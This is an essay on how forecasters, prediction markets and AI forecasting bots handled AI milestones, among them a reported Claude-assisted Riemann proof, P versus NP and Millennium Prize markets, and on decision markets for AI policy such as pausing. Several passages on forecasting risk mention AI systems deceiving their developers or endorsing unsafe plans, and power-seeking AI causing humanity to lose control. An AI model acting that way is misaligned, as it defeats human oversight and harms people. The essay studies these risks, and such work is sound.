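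But stale forecasts can explain only part of Metaculus' error, because people who made fresh forecasts were badly wrong too. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that the proof came as a complete surprise, Gulf News reported.

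A median also doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gives to an early date. Someone who expects a constant chance each year, with a median in mid-2035, gives about 8% to the first year and 0.9% to the first 40 days. The proof was a big surprise for such a forecaster, though they had not ruled it out. Claude itself did worse when asked about a 40-day window, giving 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later concluded that its main mistake had been to overlook that people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

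It is harder to judge how much the quasi-Riemann result should have changed the odds of the next stage. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved, and still found the full proof far more shocking. In hindsight, forecasters gave the last stage too low a chance after the earlier ones had succeeded, as people often do in staged forecasts. But experts in the mathematics had good reason to think that a large gap remained.

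### From announcement to prize

The proof went through its first two stages in a day. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Before anyone had verified the proof, the mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was correct, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Maynard warned that a Lean proof can be valid but prove something slightly different from what its author intended.

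Two Lean organizations ruled this out on November 21. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and separate programs checked the proof.

The remaining stages depend on journals and a committee. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) allows a prize only if a qualifying outlet published the solution at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it.

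| Stage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announcement | November 20, 2026 |
| Computer verification | November 21, 2026 |
| Publication in a qualifying outlet | Not yet |
| Two years after publication | End of 2028 at the earliest |
| Prize | Undecided |

Alpöge released only the Lean version and said that he still had to master all of the mathematics before writing it up, so publication could take a long time. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that discussions continue. Grigori Perelman was awarded the prize for another Millennium problem in 2010, about seven years after his final preprints. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists two statuses for each problem, and on November 23 it showed the Riemann hypothesis as "solved"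 mathematically but "active" at the institute.

Contracts on "solving" the Riemann hypothesis can therefore resolve years apart. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires publication in a prestigious journal, so a proof that computers verified in 2026 could still be published too late to count. Its traders must also decide whether Alpöge's proof was mainly the work of an AI or a collaboration. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude's later advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

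In February 2026, that market had only 16 traders and showed 75% for no proof by 2028. The 75% is a poor guide to what traders believed, because under its rules the market resolves "N/A" if nobody produces a proof in time. Everyone then normally gets their stake back, so traders who correctly expected no proof would earn nothing. For the same reason, the apparent 25% chance of a proof is weak evidence that these traders were far more optimistic than forecasters on Metaculus. The market is more useful as a conditional forecast of who will find the proof if somebody does.

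Kalshi's ladder on the next Millennium Prize covers the final stage. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed these prices:

| Prize awarded before | Price | Solution must be published by |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | end of 2024 |
| 2028 | 13% | end of 2025 |
| 2029 | 33% | end of 2026 |
| 2030 | 38% | end of 2027 |
| 2035 | 58% | end of 2032 |

The prices rise with the deadlines, so they are consistent with each other, but they are hard to reconcile with the two-year rule in the last column. By June 2026, the publication deadline for a prize before 2028 had passed, and no generally accepted solution had appeared in print. A price of 13% made sense only if traders expected the institute to change its rules. Buying No at 87 cents would have earned roughly 10% a year, more than twice the 4% usually taken as the cost of waiting.

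The 33% price for a prize before 2029 also looks too high, even though AI went on to solve Millennium problems much sooner than most people expected. Traders seem to have treated solving a problem as the same thing as winning the prize.

Another problem with the ladder is that Kalshi's rules require a positive proof and generally exclude a counterexample or disproof. OpenAI's September result shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The institute's official statement of the problem allows either answer. Even if this result wins a prize, Kalshi traders could still dispute whether a breakdown counts as a "positive proof".

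### P versus NP

The Riemann proof immediately changed the market price of another milestone, a solution to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In November 2025, the same small group of Metaculus forecasters gave a median solution date of September 2072. A year later, after the Riemann proof, real-money traders raised the market's probability that the problem would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week.

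On November 23, the same week as the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the VP≠VNP conjecture. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s.

Moving from 5% to 50% changes the odds from 19 to 1 against to even. The news alone justifies that move only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as in a world where nobody does. If the news had a 60% chance of occurring in the first world, it had to have about a 3% chance in the second. That isn't absurd, given how few people expected the proofs. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction but also thought 5% had been too low, and if he was right about that, part of the move corrected an earlier error.

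The deadline ladder passes the basic test, since its price was 16% for "before 2027" and over 50% for "before 2028". But the two prices are strange together because they don't fit a constant daily chance of a solution. When Mowshowitz wrote, 37 days of 2026 remained. If a constant daily chance gave a 50% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, the chance of one in those 37 days would be only about 6%. If the daily chance implied by the 16% price continued through 2027, the total chance would be about 85%.

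The two prices therefore imply that the daily chance would drop by about 70% at New Year. There is no obvious reason to expect such a drop, particularly as a solution also takes time to verify. Mowshowitz considered 16% too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. Traders with a view on the speed of AI progress could have used it to correct the prices for every deadline, but the jump seems to have affected the nearest deadlines most.

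Science Markets, a platform that opened days before this jump, has three AI models judge its outcomes. This could shorten the wait between a result and the market's resolution. If each model were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the three would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But models that read the same press release may all make the same mistake, and then the majority's error rate would stay close to 5%.

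### Different forecasters on the same milestone

Forecasters answered several other questions about Millennium problems before the proofs of autumn 2026. On Metaculus, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counted solutions by humans or AI, while *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* counted only solutions by AI and ended in mid-2025. On Manifold, a play-money site, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* used five-year periods, and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* covered only one company.

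| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 or earlier | Metaculus (182 people) | Another problem solved before 2028 | 58% | Riemann proof in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus (75 people) | AI solves one before July 2025 | 0.8% | No |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 31% | Riemann proof, with Claude |
| November 2025 | isinlor's question (230 people) | AI solves the next one | 38% | AI involved in both 2026 solutions |
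| November 2025 | Metaculus (61 people) | Date of the next solution | September 2031 | 2026 |
| December 2025 | Manifold | OpenAI first to prove Riemann before 2027 | 5% | No, Anthropic was first |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | An additional problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% | Riemann proof |

The largest disagreement was between forecasters on two Metaculus questions. Those on the first gave a 58% chance of a solution before 2028. The median forecast on the second was September 2031, with only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. The first question had closed to new forecasts by January 2025, so its figure may be much older than the second's.

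Metaculus and Manifold also differed on AI's role. Interpolating between the quartiles of the second group's forecast gives about a 36% chance that someone would solve a problem before 2030. Multiplying this by the 38% chance that AI would solve the next one gives a 14% chance that AI would solve one before 2030, less than half of Manifold's 31% from a few months earlier. This estimate is rough because an early solution is more likely to come from AI than a late one is, which probably explains part of the gap. Manifold's more optimistic users may explain another part.

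A stricter question shows how small groups add noise to forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In January 2025, 14 forecasters gave a median date of December 2033 and a 39% chance of this happening before 2030, higher than the 36% chance the other group later gave to a solution of any kind. By November 2025, with 20 forecasters, the median had moved to June 2035.

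The superforecaster panel and the Kalshi market can't be compared as directly, because the panel forecast a solution and the market forecast a prize. Kalshi traders gave a 38% chance of a prize before 2030, which would require someone to publish a solution by the end of 2027. Seven months earlier, Metaculus' forecasters had given less than a 25% chance of publication by then. The real-money market's probability was higher, but its traders appear to have ignored the required two-year wait between publication and prize, which may explain the difference.

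These cases don't show that any one method is best. The Metaculus group with the 2031 median and the superforecaster panel both gave a low chance to a solution in 2026. Groups within Metaculus differed as much as the methods did, which suggests that the number of forecasters, when they last updated and the exact wording of the question mattered at least as much as whether they were trading.

### Do errors run in one direction?

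People remember the Olympiad, Riemann and P versus NP cases because they were surprises, so these cases don't show that people always underestimate AI. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 breakthroughs a 5% chance. About five will happen, and the forecast for each will look like an embarrassing underestimate, while the other 95 or so won't make the news.

Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.8% chance of an AI solution before July 2025, and those on Manifold gave a 5% chance that OpenAI would be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both were good forecasts that attracted little attention. But when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025, it found that forecasters had overestimated the score models would achieve on one test. Epoch AI thought the miss might be due to chance and advised forecasters not to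 read much into it, noting that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

Selection also makes successful predictions look more impressive. In July 2026, a social media user known as Myk published a story set on November 21, 2026, in which the Riemann hypothesis had just been solved. The Lean verification happened on that day. If 1,000 people each name a random day in the next ten years, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be within a day of the right date.

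Matt Schwartz's prediction is slightly stronger evidence because he bet on it. In December 2024, he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and won $200. Mowshowitz points out that Litt could easily have hedged at those odds. Someone in Litt's position who could buy Yes elsewhere at 10 cents, for example, could have guaranteed a profit.

A fair test of whether forecasters underestimate AI progress must count every question from a set fixed in advance. The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament meet that standard and support the view that forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed also meet it, but show no such simple pattern. The evidence for underestimation is strongest for hard mathematical and academic tests. It may not apply to later stages, as Kalshi's high prices for an early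 Millennium Prize show. A forecaster who moved every AI date earlier after the Riemann proof would probably have made those prices less accurate.

Forecasters' general beliefs about AI affect their predictions for particular tests. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. A panel's average forecast can therefore depend on whom the organizer invites.

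### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Most use an ordinary model such as Claude with a "scaffold", a program that guides it through research and breaks the work into smaller tasks. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best AI systems and the best humans too close to say which forecast better, though the AI systems were perhaps slightly ahead in finance and slightly behind elsewhere.

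The comparison depends on a Metaculus skill score. Top professional forecasters score about 36, and the column estimated that the best AI systems score about 31, after adding nine months of progress to account for their scaffolds. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.9 points a month, these systems would catch up in a little under six months, around the start of 2027. Both the estimate and the trend are rough, and some people in the field thought scaffolds added more than nine months of progress.

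Direct contests between humans and bots have had similar results. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th. Two of the ten best humans in spring were again in the top ten, as were two of the bots that had placed there. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the rankings. AI models outperform ordinary people more clearly. On ForecastBench, a separate test, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025 as AI models moved ahead.

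Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are skeptical of near-term superintelligence, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that these events depend so much on chance that good forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off near those of the professionals. Another year or two of improvement at the current rate would mean the limit is higher than they thought.

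Speed gives AI systems an advantage over people even if their forecasts are no more accurate. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out a probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, whereas a bot can bet on hundreds of markets every week. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that a bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the bot had used up most of the easy profits and faced competition from similar systems. The result may also be unrepresentative, since founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

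These profits suggest that bots now trade many contracts that people used to neglect, but probably the ones that settle soon. In April 2026, a Manifold ladder on AI solving a major mathematical conjecture gave 68% for the 2032 deadline and 66% for the 2033 deadline. Trading on that inconsistency would have guaranteed a profit of about 2% in play money, but only after years of waiting. In June, Kalshi's prices for a Millennium Prize were still inconsistent with the institute's rules, although bots were already active on Kalshi. A trader who can multiply money within months has little reason to lock it up for a return of 10% a year.

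A sponsor could instead pay for the forecast directly. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's AI system whether colds would become half as common by 2040, the system answered in five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. It gave a probability of 7%, close to Preseen's 8.8% and within a human superforecaster's range of 5–10%. At that price, a sponsor could ask for a probability at every stage of an AI project and repeat the questions each week, which would also keep the forecasts from going stale.

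The two systems could agree and both be wrong. FutureSearch's system reached 7% by listing biological, commercial and practical requirements that all had to be met, a method that can make the final outcome look too unlikely. Preseen's system may have used the same method. The two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, and the column's author didn't accept either figure. Bots have a track record on questions that resolve within months, but hardly any on events decades away. The earlier tournament also suggests that skill at general forecasting didn't fully carry over to forecasting AI progress.

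## Conditional questions about AI and their use in decisions

In 2025, a member of the forum LessWrong drafted three linked Manifold markets about building AGI safely. They concern corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The first market is about whether the company that builds the first AGI will put corrigibility above every other goal it gives the system. The second is about whether, a year later, leading AI researchers and leading AI systems will agree on a clear plan for making further development safe. The third resolves the same way as the second, but only if the first resolved Yes. The markets use Metaculus' four-test question to determine when AGI has arrived.

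| What happens | Corrigibility first? | Agreed plan? | Agreed plan, if corrigibility first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2050 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| AGI, developer has other priorities | No | Yes or No, a year later | Refund |
| AGI, corrigibility first, plan a year later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI, corrigibility first, no plan a year later | Yes | No | No |

A trader who buys Yes in the third market for 60 units of play money gains 40 units in the third row, loses 60 in the fourth and gets the stake back in the others. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, and its developer then has a 20% chance of putting corrigibility first, the bet has a 16% chance of not being refunded. A trader who thinks the right price is 70 therefore expects to gain only 1.6 units, or 2.7% of the stake. If AGI arrives in 2033, as Metaculus estimated in December 2025, the third market won't resolve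 until 2034, when the money may have a very different value.

The prices also imply a probability that has no market of its own. Suppose the markets give a 20% chance that the developer puts corrigibility first, a 30% chance of an agreed plan, and a 60% chance of an agreed plan if corrigibility comes first. The chance *x* of an agreed plan when the developer has other priorities then satisfies 0.30 = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80*x*, so *x* is 22.5%. An agreed plan is therefore nearly three times as likely when the developer puts corrigibility first, but this doesn't show that putting corrigibility first causes the difference.

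One problem is that the markets measure whether developers agree on a plan, which doesn't show that the plan is safe. Their author intended to ask three leading AI models whether at least 90% of leading developers had agreed on a plan, and to check the answers against discussions among human experts. Experts can agree on a plan that fails, and a deceptive AI model might endorse one. Another problem is that a company that chooses corrigibility may also be more careful in other ways, which could produce the whole difference.

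### Carlsmith's six premises

Other forecasters have divided the risk from AI into more stages. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The report multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, which Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

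| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, running product | Superforecasters, running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build highly capable AI systems that plan | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
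| High-impact failures: power-seeking systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment: humanity as a whole loses control | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' joint probability for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's, but for the first four it was slightly lower than his. Most of the disagreement comes from the fifth premise, which Carlsmith considers eight times as probable as they do. Evidence about whether a costly failure could grow into a total loss of control would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Carlsmith points out that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, so it isn't clear that forecasting skill helps with it.

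The superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The multiple-stage fallacy is one possible reason, but taking medians can also produce such a gap on its own. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 30%, a second gives them 30% and 90%, and a third gives both 30%. The median for each premise is 30%, and the product of the medians is 9%. But multiplying each person's own probabilities gives 27%, 27% and 9%, with a median of 27%.

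When asked about each step separately, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both, though the second forecast extends 130 years beyond the first.

The way the report divides the risk may also affect the answers. Eli objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report treats safety as the default and catastrophe as requiring many steps. Someone could instead list the steps needed to make catastrophe extremely unlikely, and multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith had already raised the overall estimate from 5% to more than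 10% a year after writing it. Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for decades because the premises run to 2070.

### Finding informative questions

A forecaster who can't wait until 2070 for an answer needs earlier events that would change the estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events in *Conditional Trees*, interviewing 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Each person estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and 8 superforecasters and 11 experts rated the most promising ones.

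The ratings measure value of information, the amount by which learning the answer should reduce uncertainty about extinction. Let *p* be the current probability of extinction, *q* the chance that the nearer event happens, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the probabilities of extinction with and without that event. The value of information is

H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀),

where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures uncertainty in bits. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would also change the forecast. Dividing by H(*p*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer should remove.

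One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. That person saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if this happened and lower it to about 0.05% otherwise. Learning the answer would therefore reduce the expected uncertainty about extinction from 0.0114 to 0.0085 bits, or by about 25%.

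These are some of the superforecasters' average ratings:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Change in extinction risk if it happens | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of basic services or rights | 16% | ×13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | ×2.5 | 1.68% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and cheaply | 39% | ×1.9 | 1.37% |
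| A costly incident reveals deception by a top lab's AI system | 32% | ×3.2 | 0.98% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 43% | ×1.1 | 0.27% |

The first question also ranked first among the experts' 2030 questions, but the superforecasters' average depends heavily on one person, who expected it to remove 25% of the uncertainty, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Even the best of these questions would leave almost all of the uncertainty unresolved.

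McCaslin and colleagues found that their 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The comparison favors the interview questions, because most of them had already passed a screening for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity.

Seven superforecasters also considered combinations of events. If experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030, and by 2050 AI had unintentionally killed over a million people without an effective response, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither happened, it would roughly halve. But the 0.94% starting estimate had been only 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier, and two people's revisions account for much of that increase.

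The earliest deadlines are in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters change their minds as they had expected to. Anyone can now forecast four of the indicators, and the risk of extinction given each answer, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

Market prices allow a faster test on shorter-term questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight AI models to propose an informative event for each of 293 Polymarket questions, then measured how far the price moved between the day before the event resolved and the day after. If prices behave like well-calibrated probabilities, the average of a suitable measure of these moves over many questions equals the value of information.

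The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 57%. Picking random times scored 0.007 bits, and picking the largest move in hindsight scored 0.129 bits. Newer models may do better, but some of the largest moves come from surprises nobody could have named in advance.

Small differences in a question's wording greatly affected how much its answer moved the market price. For a market on whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the price by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted. A question about a formal finding on AI could similarly resolve after traders have reacted if reporters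 describe the evidence first.

### When pausing looks harmful

An event can be informative without being something anybody should try to cause or prevent. A fire engine outside a house is strong evidence of fire damage, but sending it away would make the damage worse. It is easy to make the same mistake with conditional prices on AI policy, by treating evidence of an outcome as a cause of it.

Suppose an AI lab is about to test a new model, and pauses development only if the tests show clear danger. The chance of a serious incident depends on both the test results and the pause:

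| Test result | Chance of this result | Incident if the lab pauses | Incident if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear danger | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| No clear danger | 80% | 3% | 5% |

Pausing lowers the risk in both rows. A policy of always pausing would give an overall risk of 8.4% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%), compared with 14% for never pausing. But before the tests, traders know that a pause would indicate clear danger, so a conditional contract on an incident should cost 30 cents given a pause and 5 cents given no pause. Anyone who took this difference as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that it makes an incident six times as likely.

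Better-informed traders wouldn't remove this error, because both prices correctly reflect what people would learn from a pause but don't measure its effect. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses the standard notation for this difference, where P(A|B) is the chance of A if someone observes B and P(A|do(B)) is the chance of A if someone makes B happen. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point earlier, in 2015, using the example of a US election, where whatever makes a candidate win may also affect what happens afterwards.

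### Hanson's case for decision markets

Hanson has argued since 1999 that conditional prices can guide decisions. In a decision market, people trade on an outcome under each option, and the decision-maker compares the prices. In a 2002 talk (*Conditional Markets*), Hanson compared the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes Hanson's proposals to choose aid projects by their predicted effect on deaths and to compare companies' share prices with and without their chief executives. Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. Decision markets are appealing because anyone who knows something about an option's consequences can profit by correcting its price, without having to persuade a committee.

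Dynomight argues that the problem in the pausing example remains even if the market makes the decision, which is meant to keep the choice from revealing hidden facts. Suppose a board will flip one of two coins and wants heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The board will flip whichever coin has the higher contract price and refund bets on the other.

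If traders will learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, its contract is almost risk-free. A buyer wins a dollar if the coin always lands heads and gets a refund if it always lands tails, so the price should rise towards a dollar. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid coin B's contract far above coin A's.

In that version, the prices are right by the time the market closes. In another version, the board is equally likely to decide before the truth comes out or after. Let *U* be the price of coin B beforehand. If the decision comes first, the board flips coin B, and the contract is worth 59 cents on average. If the truth comes first, the contract is worth a dollar with probability 0.59 and a refund of *U* otherwise. So

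*U* = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41*U*),

which gives a price of about 74 cents. By the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of heads would outbid the 60% coin, and a board that decided early would lose 17 percentage points.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this while the market refunds bets below some cut-off price. A trader's profit then depends only on what happens above the cut-off, so two traders who agree about those cases but disagree about the rest would bid the same amount, even though they expect different results overall.

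In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin examples are biased but considers the cause avoidable. The bias arises only when new information appears after people trade and before somebody decides. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that even then, prices rarely point to the wrong option. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often real decision-makers can avoid the problem, and less about the mathematics.

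Hanson recommends letting decision-makers trade, or publishing what they know. Suppose the lab in the pausing example published its test results before the market opened. If the tests showed clear danger, the contracts would cost 30 cents with a pause and 50 cents without one, and the difference would reflect the pause's true benefit. But publication might reveal trade secrets or dangerous details. Letting employees trade would conflict with Kalshi's ban on insider trading and could give them a reason to choose the option they had bet on.

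Hanson recommends that organizations announce when they will decide and use prices from a short period just before the decision. If they don't know when they will be ready, they can hold a series of markets with "wait" as an extra option. A lab could do this for a monthly choice between pausing and continuing, but not for a decision forced overnight by an alarming test result.

Traders may also have reasons to cause a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting the worse option chosen. For example, suppose option A has an 80% chance of success but trades at 70%, while option B has a 60% chance and trades at 30%. The market uses an LMSR with *b* at $100, and the organization picks the option with the higher price. If the last trader honestly raises A to 80%, they expect to earn $2.57.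 If they instead lower A to 55% and raise B to 60%, the organization picks B and refunds the bets on A, and the trader expects to earn $19.20.

Some cryptocurrency projects already use a form of futarchy in which traders compare a token's price if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can raise the price if the proposal passes without creating any value, and argues that human reviewers must screen proposals.

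### The price of randomizing

Choosing by lottery breaks the link between the decision and hidden information. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains how to pay traders under a lottery. Every option must have some chance of winning. If an option's chance is φ, a contract on it pays 1/φ dollars instead of one, with no refund if another option wins.

Suppose the tests have shown clear danger, and the lab will pause with 95% probability and continue with 5%. A contract pays $20 if the lab continues and an incident occurs. If the chance of an incident when the lab continues is 50%, the contract's expected value is 0.05 × 0.5 × $20, or 50 cents, which matches that chance. Traders can therefore bet according to their beliefs, but the contract pays nothing 97.5% of the time, and its sponsor must be able to pay $20 on each contract.

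Hanson suggests a milder lottery, in which an organization randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made, so it never has to make a change it considers harmful. A reader objected that traders would have to bet specifically on the random cases, and the pausing example supports the objection. If the lab randomly cancels 5% of its pauses, an ordinary contract on an incident without a pause still costs only about 5.6 cents, because most of the cases it covers had no clear danger. A contract that counts only when the lottery cancels a planned pause would cost the correct 50 cents, but it has a 1% chance of counting (0.20 × 0.05), so traders have little reason to research it.

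In each case where the lottery cancels a pause, the chance of an incident rises from 30% to 50%. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average risk across all new models. Even so, few labs would want to explain after an incident that they knew about the danger and continued because of a random number.

Deciding by lottery is much easier to defend when the decision-maker has no strong preference. If a company can't decide whether to hold a model back for another month of testing, it expects to lose little by flipping a coin. Bets on each option then have a 50% chance of counting, which also gives traders more reason to place them.

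### Which AI decisions could use these prices now

A conditional price is most useful when the outcome will be known soon, each option has a realistic chance, enough people want to trade, and everyone accepts the same judge. Astral Codex Ten notes that many of the most important questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve, and that platforms have little reason to work on these problems while sports betting is so profitable.

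| Decision | Early indicator | Chance that each option counts | Trading interest | Agreed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for another month before release | Serious flaw found within 90 days of release | Good in close cases | Low without a subsidy | An outside evaluator chosen in advance |
| Allow more AI chip sales to China | Chinese models' rank after a year | Good when the policy is in doubt | Probably high | A public leaderboard |
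| Pause after tests show clear danger | Serious incident within a year | Very low for continuing | Uncertain | Difficult if the lab controls the evidence |
| Put corrigibility first in AGI | None that experts agree on | Low | Low | None |

Extra testing is the best candidate. Companies release models often, so they could repeat the market, randomize the close cases and build a record of how accurate the prices were. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious flaw, and give the evaluator the same access whether or not they delayed the release. They would probably also have to fund an automated market maker, since the question is too specialized to attract many traders.

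A market on chip sales would attract more traders, but governments are unlikely to decide on sales by lottery and may act on secret intelligence. If officials allow sales only when they believe Chinese companies are far behind, the conditional price will make sales look safer than they are. Dynomight suggests treating such prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to examine skeptically. A government could ask traders and experts what they think officials know, and adjust its reading of the price accordingly.

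For decisions about a pause or an AGI's basic goals, asking people directly about the effect of each option avoids refunds and dangerous experiments. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop of this kind, held after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. Professional forecasters and subject experts worked through scenarios and compared policies for reducing AI risk. They could state what they thought a policy would cause, rather than what its adoption would reveal, but nobody can check their estimates for policies that governments don't adopt.
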